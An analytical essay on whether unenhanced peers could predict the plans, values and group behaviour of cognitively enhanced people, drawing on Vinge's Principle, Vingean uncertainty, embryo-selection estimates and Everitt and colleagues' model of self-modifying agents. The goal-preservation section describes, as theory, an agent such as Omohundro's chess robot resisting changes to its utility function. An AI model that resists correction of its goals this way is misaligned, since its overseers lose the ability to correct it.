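# How predictable cognitively enhanced people would be: their plans, their values and their groups

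## The question and its terms

Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence by any method, including drugs, brain implants, genetic selection or editing, and close work with computers. An enhanced person is someone whose intelligence has been deliberately raised, before or after birth. Their peers are the unenhanced people they live and work with. The question is whether peers could still anticipate what an enhanced person would do and want if the gain were large. Writers disagree, partly because they have different predictions in mind and partly because they imagine gains of very different sizes.

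### Vinge and the amplified human

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed "Bookworm, Run!", a story by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (2005) described its hero, Norman Simmons, as the first experimental subject, a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. Norman has a wireless link from his brain to a government database. He uses what he learns there to escape, works out from scattered facts who the local Soviet spies are, and goes to them for help in reaching Canada. Readers can easily follow his reasoning because it stays at the human level.

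The sequel Vinge thought important would have had an amplified human as its hero. He tried writing something similar and sent it to John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer can extrapolate a technology forward only until it produces a mind greater than the writer's own.

Campbell was judging a manuscript, and his remark is about fiction. A story needs the hero's thoughts and moves one by one, and an author less intelligent than the hero cannot supply them. The author might still be able to predict other things, such as whether the hero gets away.

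Vinge (1993) later set out the wider argument in an essay, *Technological Singularity*. He predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that existing models of the future would fail from then on. Besides the AI projects people usually imagine, he described a second route, intelligence amplification, in which people grow more capable through better networks and closer links with their computers, often without the developers recognising what they are doing. He thought this was very likely the easier route, because the human brain already embodies solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

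Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be the safer route, but he ended up unsure. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, and he thought an amplified human would keep it, whereas a creature built from nothing might turn out more benign. Twelve years later he repeated the objection, quoting his friend Mike Gannis on "bloody baggage", and accepted it as valid. He proposed encouraging public research, since nobody can ban secret military research, and letting as many people as possible share the benefits.

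In the 1993 essay, Vinge also argued that a mind of fixed capacity would end up repeating itself if it lived for thousands of years, so a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow. He asked whether a mind enlarged that far would still have any "fellow-feeling" for the person it began as, but he gave no answer and offered no evidence. He was imagining enormous growth. By "strong superhumanity" he meant a mind different in kind from a human one, not just faster, and he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years.

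### Four things to predict

Campbell doubted that anyone could write down what an amplified human would think and do. Vinge worried about what such a person would want, and about what a class of them would do to everyone else. To see how these concerns differ, suppose a shopkeeper who is bad with numbers hires a brilliant accountant.

The shopkeeper cannot foresee her plan, meaning the sequence of actions a person chooses to reach a goal. He does not know which expenses she will move into which year, or whether she will turn the shop into a company. If he could work this out beforehand, he would not need her. Vinge's Principle generalizes this point to say that anyone who could predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do would be as capable as that agent.

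He can still predict with confidence that his tax bill will fall and that the return will pass inspection. He bases this on his beliefs that she is good at the job and is trying to do it, without considering any of the steps.

Whether she is trying to do it depends on her final values, the things she wants for their own sake. She wants a low tax bill for the shop only as a means to something else, which may be the shopkeeper's welfare, the pleasure of a tidy ledger, or her own wealth. Any of these motives could produce the same excellent tax returns for years, so the shopkeeper could forecast her results well and still know little about which one motivates her. Suppose she then finds a way to transfer some of his money to herself that he would never detect. If she takes the money, his forecast fails because he was wrong about what she wanted, even though he was right about how clever she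 was.

If the accountant had three partners of equal ability and every shop in town used the firm, the shopkeeper might know all four accountants well and still not know what they would do together. They might check one another's books, so that a thief among them would soon be caught. They might agree to double the fees, which none of them could do alone. A group's behaviour depends on how its members bargain and whom they answer to, as well as on what each of them is like.

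In one respect, the comparison makes the position of an enhanced person's peers look better than it would be. The accountant outclasses the shopkeeper only in accounting, and the shopkeeper can ask another accountant for a second opinion. People living alongside someone far more able than all of them at everything could get a second opinion at that level only from another enhanced person.

### How large a gain

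Most writers measure the gap in IQ points. Test makers give a test to a sample of the population, rank the raw scores, and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean, between 85 and 115. An IQ of 130 is a place in a ranking, above about 98 percent of people. It does not mean 30 percent more intelligence than average, because the scale has no true zero and no unit of thinking.

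A ranking runs out when the people do. On the bell curve about one person in a billion stands six standard deviations above the mean, at IQ 190, which makes roughly eight people alive today. At seven standard deviations, IQ 205, the rate is one in 10^12, and fewer people than that have ever lived. Forum debates about enhancement nonetheless mention people with an IQ of 300. The distance from the mean would be

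(300 − 100) / 15 ≈ 13.3 standard deviations,

and the curve puts about one person in 10^40 that high. Test makers norm their tests on samples of a few thousand, so real tests lose their footing long before 190, and at 300 there is nobody to rank and nobody to rank them against. "IQ 300" expresses the idea of someone vastly cleverer than anyone, and no measurement stands behind it.

Strong and extreme enhancement therefore need separate definitions. A strong enhancement is a gain of about 30 to 50 IQ points, which ends within or near the known human range. It would take an average person to an IQ between 130 and 150, a range that already includes millions of people, and a gifted person at 145 to the top of the distribution, where there are very few. An extreme enhancement takes a person well beyond the intelligence of anyone who has ever lived. Studies of naturally very intelligent people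 provide fairly direct evidence about strong enhancement, but applying them to extreme enhancement requires extrapolation.

Writers on cognitive enhancement use words like "strong" and "modest" loosely. The forum essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* reserves "strong" for creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level higher than anyone in the current population would be expected to reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose enhancing researchers so that they can make advanced AI safe, use "modest" in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, for people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. This is modest compared with the superintelligences they also discuss, which are millions of times larger than a human mind. But it is beyond any human on record, so when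 they expect "modestly smarter humans" to remain much like the rest of us, they are describing people nobody has observed.

### What the methods can do in 2026

No method has yet produced a strong enhancement, and even enthusiasts expect little from drugs and brain stimulation. A contributor to the forum discussion *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* wrote that stimulants work, that transcranial direct-current stimulation (a weak current through the scalp) probably does not, and that everything else is expensive and either confined to medical trials or yet to reach them. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* dismisses "nootropics", drugs taken to improve thinking, in one word. It guesses that magnetic stimulation might remove an inhibition without raising the limit of what a person can understand. These are offhand judgements and no substitute for trials.

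The distinction behind that guess, between removing a handicap and raising the upper limit of human intelligence, also applies to preventing lead poisoning. A commenter on *New cause area*, a forum post that argues for funding amplification, claims that prevention costs less than a dollar per IQ point. That would be very good value for the children concerned, but prevention would not make any of them more intelligent than healthy people already are.

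*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates that current implants make fewer than 10,000 connections with the brain, and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Nobody knows how to write software whose output would help a brain think, so the essay rates connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue as more promising.

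Embryo selection is the genetic method that parents can already buy. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A company then reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), the service costs as much as $50,000 on top of the IVF. The companies claim to have scored thousands of embryos and helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of screened babies, though not all of those parents were selecting for intelligence.

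Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, makes the boldest claims. It puts the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos at 14.3 IQ points in a batch of ten and 10.8 in a batch of five, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one gains only half the gap, about 7 points with ten embryos or 5 with five.

If the company's figures are right, a couple choosing the best of a thousand embryos could expect to gain about 15 IQ points, half of the smallest strong enhancement. The highest and lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve lie 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, and for five draws the average gap is 2.33. Both of the company's figures therefore imply that predicted IQ varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best of a thousand draws lies 3.24 standard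 deviations above the mean on average, which is about 15 points.

Other estimates are lower. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of about 2.5 points from five embryos and 3 from ten, and many couples get only two or three viable embryos from a cycle, as Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) notes. An older model in *Embryo selection*, which allows for failed implantations and miscarriages, gives 0.39 and 0.68 points for two groups of real patients. Polyakov's *Want a tall, smart child?* (2026) puts the gain at "perhaps a few IQ points" and adds that the scores derive from people now in their fifties and sixties, who grew up in a different environment. Nucleus has a larger data set than the 2019 researchers had, so some improvement is plausible, but it tested its score on a short reasoning test and then adjusted the result upward for the test's unreliability. According to Freedom Bunker,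 the US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown that it could identify the highest-IQ embryo in a group, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The company began scoring embryos only in 2025, so the children who could settle the question are infants at most.

Advocates expect strong enhancement to come from gene editing, which is the method furthest from use. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives the reasoning for editing at the start of life. The expected gain in a trait equals the gain in the polygenic score, in standard deviations, times the correlation between score and trait. Existing scores explain a little over 12 percent of the variance in IQ, and the square root of that gives a correlation of about one third. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations, through many edits or repeated rounds of selection among cells, should therefore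 raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This assumes that thousands of small effects would still add up in a genome unlike any that has existed. The essay labels its summary table "made-up numbers". It also describes a more immediate obstacle, which is that nobody fully understands how to put a cell with such a genome into the chemical state from which a healthy child can develop.

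The same essay gives an optimistic upper limit of 2 or 3 standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points) for adults, because many cells would not be edited and the brain's early learning periods would be over. In the discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, the founder of a company working on the problem says that making many edits at once is a key technology for both adults and embryos, and that progress on it is slow but significant.

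Even if embryo enhancement succeeded in 2026, the children would not be working researchers for 20 to 25 years, as another commenter on *New cause area* points out. Unless a treatment for adults arrives first, evidence about how enhanced people behave has to come from substitutes: people who are highly intelligent by nature, and people whose brains have been altered with drugs or electrodes for other reasons.

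## Can a less intelligent observer anticipate a more intelligent person's plans?

The theoretical case that a less intelligent observer can't anticipate a more intelligent person's plans comes mostly from chess, where the players' goals are known and the score shows who is better at achieving them. In 1997 the IBM program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 games to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of university lecture notes. Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, so they could not have foreseen all of its moves.

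### Vinge's Principle

That inference is Vinge's Principle. The version in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety theory, comes to this when its premises are written out:

1. Suppose an observer can tell, unaided and in time, which move Deep Blue will make in any position.
2. Anyone who knows which move to make in chess can make it.
3. A player who makes Deep Blue's move in every position plays as well as Deep Blue.
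4. The observer plays worse than Deep Blue.
5. So the supposition is false, and in some positions the observer cannot tell what Deep Blue will do.

The second premise is safer in chess than elsewhere. A medical student might foresee exactly where a surgeon will cut but lack the manual skill to make the cut. For people, then, the argument covers only decisions. An observer who could predict every decision a cleverer person makes could decide as well as she does.

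A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper, though the reader conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Someone with that much time could also use the same calculations to play as well as Deep Blue, so being able to predict its moves still means being able to play at its level. The method can't be applied to an enhanced person, because nobody has a listing of what her brain will do.

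The conclusion is only that the observer will fail in some positions, and it would hold even if he failed in one out of a thousand. It also does not establish how much worse prediction gets as the gap in ability widens, which only experiments on players of unequal strength could measure.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and they had reason to think it would often succeed. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while being fairly sure of their result.

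The observer's prediction of who will win draws on more than the probabilities he gives to individual moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with a thought experiment. At each turn, the observer writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue could make. Even if he has no idea which of 20 legal moves is best, he can honestly give each of them 5 percent. A second program, RandomBlue, then takes Deep Blue's place and picks its moves at random, using the observer's probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

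Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a game turns on ten positions. Each offers three plausible moves, and only one of them keeps the win. The observer's favourite is the right move half the time, and each of the other two is right a quarter of the time. Deep Blue finds the right move 99.9 percent of the time. The chances over all ten positions, treating them as independent, are:

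- The observer foresees every move: 0.5^10 ≈ 0.1 percent.
- Deep Blue keeps the win: 0.999^10 ≈ 99 percent.
- RandomBlue keeps the win: (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²)^10 = 0.375^10 ≈ 0.005 percent.

An observer may be 99 percent sure who will win even though he can hardly ever foresee the whole sequence of moves. He is confident because he knows that Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good, and the probabilities he assigns to its moves don't include this knowledge. If he could work out every consequence of every move, those probabilities would be enough to predict the winner, but he would then know the best move himself and have nothing left to be unsure about.

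When Deep Blue plays a move the observer thought unlikely, he should expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue has compared that move with the one he expected and rated it higher. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Similarly, peers who are confident of an enhanced person's ability should take a baffling act as good news if they share her aims. If they doubt her aims, the act should worry them more than an ordinary person's mistake would.

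Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* makes the same argument about human players, using the example of Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur guessing either man's next move can only pick the best move he can see, so in a given position he makes the same guess for both. He expresses his belief that Kasparov is better only by giving Kasparov a higher probability of winning.

Yudkowsky's other example is similar to that of the shopkeeper's accountant. When a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

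One commenter objected that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, whatever path it takes, and nobody thinks this makes gravity intelligent. Another commenter pointed out that you can calculate where the ball ends up from the probability of each bounce, without mentioning any goal. To predict that Kasparov wins, you need to know that he is trying to win as well as the probabilities of his moves.

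### When the observer does not know the goal

Chess supplies that last piece of knowledge for free, and life often does not. Suppose an enhanced person takes over a struggling hospital, and that she achieves 95 percent of what she sets out to do. Her peers think there is a 50 percent chance that she wants to cure as many patients as possible, a 30 percent chance that she wants to make the hospital rich, and a 20 percent chance that she wants a base for a political career. If the three goals would leave the hospital in three different states, the best forecast her peers can make is that it will become excellent at curing people, and its probability is

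0.95 × 0.50 = 47.5 percent.

If she were infallible, this would rise only to 50 percent, while if her peers learned her goal, it would rise to as much as 95 percent. An ordinary administrator whose goal everyone knows and who succeeds 60 percent of the time is easier to forecast than she is. In this example, the peers' uncertainty about her values limits their forecasts far more than their lower intelligence does.

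Her ability does make it matter more that her peers don't know her goals. Suppose that a failed attempt leaves the hospital as it was. If an administrator fails 90 percent of the time, his peers can predict with 90 percent confidence that nothing will change, without knowing what he wants. They can't predict that for someone who succeeds 95 percent of the time, because what happens then depends almost entirely on what she is trying to do.

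*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that superintelligences or "posthumans" would have the technology to make the world fit their desires, so anyone who worked out their values could predict roughly what the world would become. His prediction depends on their having enormous power. A strongly enhanced person would work among other people with plans of their own, and for many of her goals, 95 percent would be a generous estimate of her chance of success.

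Peers could try to infer what she wants using a method from the Arbital entry. If a short description fits everything an agent's past actions have brought about, the observer treats it as the agent's goal and expects more of the same. But several motives can fit years of good results equally well, as with the shopkeeper and his accountant. The method also assumes that her goal stays the same as her intelligence grows, which is disputed.

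### Where prediction gets easier

Vinge's Principle applies only where perfect play is out of the observer's reach. Anyone who learns the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, and no opponent, however intelligent, can beat them on the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that every game takes place inside a much more complicated world. A machine that can only draw at tic-tac-toe might get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Conversely, a novice who cannot predict a chess program's moves still knows that it will not knock over the board.

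Peers could predict an enhanced person better in a job with few permitted actions, as long as she kept to them. The evidence from chess machines overstates how well an observer could predict her, because programmers chose the machines' goal and the rules of chess limited their moves. Nobody chooses a person's goals in that way, and she can do things her job doesn't permit.

Observers can also get around the principle by predicting from past behaviour. Colleagues do not need to out-think someone to notice that she answers her mail at midnight or that she has kept every promise for twelve years. Copying these habits would not make them as capable as she is, so the third premise of the argument does not apply. Past behaviour is least useful for predicting what she will do in situations she has never faced before. Peers may most want a forecast in those situations, which also give a clever person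 the most room to come up with something new.

Peers can also base predictions on needs that many different goals share. Arbital's entry describes finding a giant alien machine. Without knowing its purpose, we could guess that its pipes are metal so that they keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables are there to carry electricity efficiently. Agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, which theorists call instrumental convergence. The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, concluded only that such shared sub-goals would make a superintelligent machine's behaviour "slightly more predictable".

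"Slightly" seems right for people too. All three of the hospital director's possible goals require a hospital that can pay its bills, so her peers can be confident that she will start by fixing the accounts. But since she would do this whatever her goal, they can't learn which goal she has by watching her do it. Their forecasts would be good in the first year and would fail when the hospital had money to spare and she had to decide how to spend it.

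### Strategies an observer would not recognise

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. The usual cause is superior intelligence, but Yudkowsky points out that a program less capable than a person overall can still baffle people by searching among options they rarely consider. Peers therefore cannot conclude that an enhanced person's behaviour is clever just because they find it strange.

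In a stronger form of the condition, the observer would not recognise the winning strategy even if somebody showed it to him. The standard example, from *Strong uncontainability*, is an air conditioner. Someone from the tenth century, asked how a person in the twentieth might cool a house, might sensibly suggest building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but would not suggest an air conditioner. Even if you gave him the exact blueprint, he would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because the design depends on the relation between pressure and temperature in a gas and on an electric motor to drive the compressor, and the blueprint explains neither.

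People in the tenth century were the same species as people in the twentieth but lacked a thousand years of discoveries, so the example is less directly relevant to enhanced people than it looks. An enhanced person knows the same physics as her colleagues on the day of her treatment. She could become strongly uncontainable to them only by discovering things they do not know, and once she published, they would begin to catch up. The danger is greatest if an enhanced person, or a group of them, makes discoveries quickly and keeps them secret.

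Nobody knows how many such discoveries remain. Those who expect many argue that people in the tenth century also thought they understood the world, and that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have found the real laws. They consider human psychology a likely place for surprises, because it is complicated and people have already found unexpected ways to exploit it. Those who expect fewer point to subjects that seem complete. Chemists, for example, understand reactions well enough to be sure that no one will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The sceptics also cite the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in so large a universe. Faster-than-light travel would make this even harder to explain, so the lack of any sign is weak evidence that such travel is impossible. Both arguments suggest that peers can be fairly confident about what an enhanced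 chemist cannot make with ordinary reagents, but much less confident about what an enhanced negotiator cannot persuade them to do.

An observer who can't recognise someone's methods will also find their results harder to predict. A tenth-century householder who trusted his visitor could have predicted a cool house, but not that the refrigerants used in twentieth-century air conditioners would damage the ozone layer. An observer who knows someone's goal can predict the part of the result she is aiming at, but the rest depends on her method. Yampolskiy similarly writes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe.

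### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, went further than the other writers and offered a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

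1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. The third and fourth steps contradict each other, so the supposition is false.

This argument restates Vinge's Principle more formally, and it proves no more than the chess version did. An observer who cannot predict every decision exactly may still predict almost all of them, or predict all of them roughly. Yampolskiy accepts this. He writes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and he discusses over several pages what people might still foresee. He quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that one can at least rule out futures that the laws of physics forbid.

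The third step is weak when applied to people, because they can tell others their plans. Suppose the hospital director gives her deputy a written schedule for the coming month and keeps to it. He can then predict her decisions precisely without having become any cleverer. The proof works only if the predictor gets his answers by his own reasoning. Vinge's Principle has the same restriction, which is why its first premise needs the word "unaided". Peers can ask an enhanced person what she plans to do, but whether her answer is useful depends on her honesty.

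The argument also applies equally to large and small gaps in intelligence. If the superintelligence is replaced with a colleague one IQ point cleverer than you, each step is as strong as before. Nobody can always predict such a colleague exactly, yet people still hire her and trust her. Showing that extreme enhancement would create a new kind of difficulty therefore requires a different argument.

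Yampolskiy suggests accounting for the size of the gap with Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation shifts someone's beliefs. As a simple heuristic, he takes the amount of surprise to be proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted, but he gives no data for this. RandomBlue is a problem for any simple version of the heuristic, because it has no intelligence at all, yet a well-calibrated observer will fail to guess its moves as often as Deep Blue's. Frequent surprise shows that an observer lacks a good model of somebody, but the reason need not be a difference in intelligence.

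Vinge later softened his claim. In the preface where he told the story of Campbell's rejection letter, he wrote that the world would "pass beyond our understanding". In an online discussion of the idea organised by economist Robin Hanson, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past" (*Singularity*, 1998).

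### Could peers understand any plan once they heard it?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans could in principle understand any mind. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch's reply, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, appears in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If Rees means that our brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch says, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If Rees means that we could never understand some truths whatever tools we used, he is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

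In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argued that a brain, like any ordinary computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and that people can add to both. Even if some thoughts required special brain tissue that we lack, he said, an artificial device could replace that tissue by receiving the same signals and computing the same output. On this view, an enhanced person can think the same range of thoughts as other people but gets through them faster.

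The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why, in that case, people already differ so much. More than a fifth of American adults in a national literacy survey could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that a problem so common could not be a hardware defect. He compared these adults to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents may respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. That is possible, but he could not say what the trait was, and inherited differences in ability explain the correlation more simply.

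Other critics accept that brains are universal in this sense but deny that it helps. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog critique, argues that Deutsch makes a category mistake, because two computers that can both run any program in principle may still differ vastly in what they can do with limited memory and time. A participant in the *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* discussion separates computing from understanding. With an infinite notebook and unlimited time, he says, he could probably calculate an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without understanding the result. Another participant grants that he could come to understand anything if engineers slowly added hardware to his brain. But he says his later self could not explain it to his present self, just as he could not have explained to himself in kindergarten what group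 theory implies for semiconductors. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but without knowing why he was doing it.

That objection shows the main difficulty in applying Deutsch's view to peers. His remedy for a slow brain is to make it faster, but anyone who does that becomes enhanced. People who stay unenhanced can only take more time and write things down. Even if Deutsch is right about everything else, understanding a plan once it has been explained is a different skill from foreseeing it. A club chess player can follow an expert's commentary on every move of a game they lost and still lose the next one in the same way.

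His claim bears on whether peers could check a plan before anyone acted on it. The blueprint alone would not have persuaded a tenth-century reader that an air conditioner would work, but a patient teacher with a few instruments might have. If the same holds for an enhanced person's plans, her peers could insist on an explanation before they agreed to anything important. This would work only if the person explaining the plan wanted them to understand it and the decision could wait.

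### Results that nobody can foresee

So far we have assumed that the enhanced person can reliably judge what her actions will lead to. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that in many situations no intelligence can do this reliably. In a chaotic system, a small error in what you know about the present grows exponentially as you look further ahead. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the average weather for that time of year.

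More intelligence or better instruments improve forecasts of chaotic systems surprisingly little. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day, and making the measurements a thousand times more precise extends it by about ten, since 2^10 = 1,024. Quantum uncertainty at the atomic scale prevents the initial error from ever reaching zero. Heninger and Johnson conclude that a superintelligence could not do much better at such tasks than people do. They concede that in the simpler chaotic systems the averages stay predictable even when particular events do not. A superintelligence might also find patterns that people have missed.

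The observer who was 95 percent sure of the result, because he trusted the enhanced person to bring it about, may be overconfident if her goal depends on a chaotic process. She may fail, and he cannot tell when. Her brain may also be chaotic. Single neurons can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, though they consider it unsolved whether the whole brain is chaotic. If they are right, parts of an enhanced person's behaviour would be unpredictable to everyone, including someone more intelligent than she is. She would also find it somewhat harder to manipulate her peers, because she could not fully predict their reactions.

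The best reply to the argument from chaos is in a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, although the comment was about something else. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, even though you can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat needs no weather forecast because it measures the temperature and corrects it. People reach most of their goals this way, as when a driver finds a road closed and takes another. A more intelligent person should be better at noticing problems and fixing them.

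Correcting a plan requires quick feedback and the chance to try again. A hospital director sees infection rates every week and can change a procedure that is not working. Someone who redesigns a country's schools may wait twenty years to learn whether the children are better off, and by then those children have left school. Human forecasters do badly over such periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' predictions about world events for decades. *Playing in the dark*, a forum essay, reports that he found real skill at short range, but that even the best forecasters' accuracy drifted toward chance within a few years. He studied people within the normal range of ability, and an enhanced forecaster might stay accurate somewhat longer. But if she planned a reform that took a generation, her peers could know exactly what she wanted and judge her intelligence correctly, and still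 have little idea how the reform would turn out.

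## Would people who raise their own intelligence keep their values?

Friends who have known someone for twenty years before her treatment know a good deal about what she wants. If her final values survive the treatment, that knowledge will let them predict her behavior far better than strangers could, but they will make mistakes by relying on it if those values change.

The question applies only to people who already have values when they are treated. These are adults who undergo treatment and enhanced people of any kind who later decide to go further. A person whose parents edited her genome when she was an embryo had no earlier values to keep, and her peers would have to learn what she wants as they would with any child.

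### Gandhi and the pill

The usual reason for expecting values to survive comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent agent will try to protect its goals, a tendency theorists call goal preservation. If an agent lets someone change its goals, it will work toward the new ones and achieve less of what it originally wanted.

*Preference stability* gives the standard illustration, a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it and he judges this by his current values. He has no reason, when deciding, to care that he would later be pleased with the result.

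The argument also applies to agents without Gandhi's goodness. Omohundro's own example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot with a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it. If someone tried to alter the function so that the robot also wanted to play checkers, the robot would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess.

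Greater intelligence would help Gandhi with nearly everything he already wants. He should therefore look for a pill that makes him smarter without changing his pacifism, and each successful dose should make him better at judging the next. If people behave like this, an enhanced person's peers can expect her to want roughly the same things in twenty years as she does today.

Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. Some are rare and artificial, but others are bargains made under pressure. A very poor agent might accept payment to start wanting a marketer's products, and a defeated army might let the victor rewrite some of its goals to avoid destruction. Both would be better off accepting the change than refusing it. An enhanced person could face the same kind of choice if a government offered her the treatment on condition that she also took a drug to make her more loyal.

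Ordinary people guard their values much less closely than Gandhi does. They emigrate, go to university and have children, even though they know these things tend to change what people care about. Perhaps they think the benefits are worth it, or never consider the matter. Nobody knows whether raising their intelligence would make them more careful with their values.

### Three ways to judge a change of goals

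*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when the argument holds. In the paper's model, an agent acts on the world at every step and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It rates each option by the utility it expects right away plus γ times the utility it expects later, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

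Write h for everything that has happened once the agent has acted, u_now for its present utility function and u_next for the one it is about to adopt. Write π_now and π_next for the ways of choosing actions that go with them. V is the value of everything that comes later, and E means the expected value. Everitt and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the rating, Q:

- Hedonistic agent: Q = E[u_next(h) + γ·V(h, π_now)], where V counts later events by whatever goals the agent has at the time.
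- Ignorant agent: Q = E[u_now(h) + γ·V(h, π_now)], where V counts later events by the present goals.
- Realistic agent: Q = E[u_now(h) + γ·V(h, π_next)], where V again counts by the present goals.

Suppose a doctor's only final value is curing patients. She scores each year by the share of her patients she cures, and she discounts future years with γ = 0.9. She cures 60 percent every year, so if she keeps practicing indefinitely, her career is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. A surgeon offers her an operation that would leave her perfectly content whatever happened. If she accepted, she would work normally until the end of the year and then never treat anyone again.

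If she is hedonistic, she scores the future by the contentment she will feel, which gives 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so she has the operation. If she is ignorant, she scores it by her present goals but overlooks that she will act differently afterwards. She expects to go on curing 60 percent of her patients, so both choices score 6 and she has no preference. If she is realistic, she sees that she will stop working. The operation is then worth 0.6 for the current year and nothing after that, so she refuses.

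Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. A hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible rating by adopting a utility function that gives that rating to everything. At worst, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving it. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent never changes itself in a way that makes it act worse by its original goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that such an agent can leave its goals alone, but it required every modification to bring a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result holds however the agent breaks ties.

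People behave like the hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents at different times. Someone who takes a drug purely to feel satisfied with her life is close to the hedonistic agent. A teenager who starts smoking, sure that he can stop whenever he chooses, makes the ignorant agent's mistake, because he predicts his later choices from his present wants. Gandhi is like the realistic agent, and we can expect people to preserve their goals only to the extent that they are like him.

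### What people would need in order to be like Gandhi

Gandhi knows what he values and what the pill will do, and he can refuse that change without giving up anything else. People who raise their own intelligence would have each of these advantages only partly, if at all.

Most people could not write down their utility function. In *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would want to clarify their goals. A machine built to play both chess and checkers has to decide how much each is worth relative to the other. A person who values both honesty and kindness has usually never decided how much unkindness a truth is worth, and she gets by because the two rarely conflict seriously. If she became much better at working out what her beliefs imply, she would find more of these conflicts and have to settle them. She could not protect this tradeoff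 during the treatment because she had never settled it, and someone who began with the same values might settle it differently.

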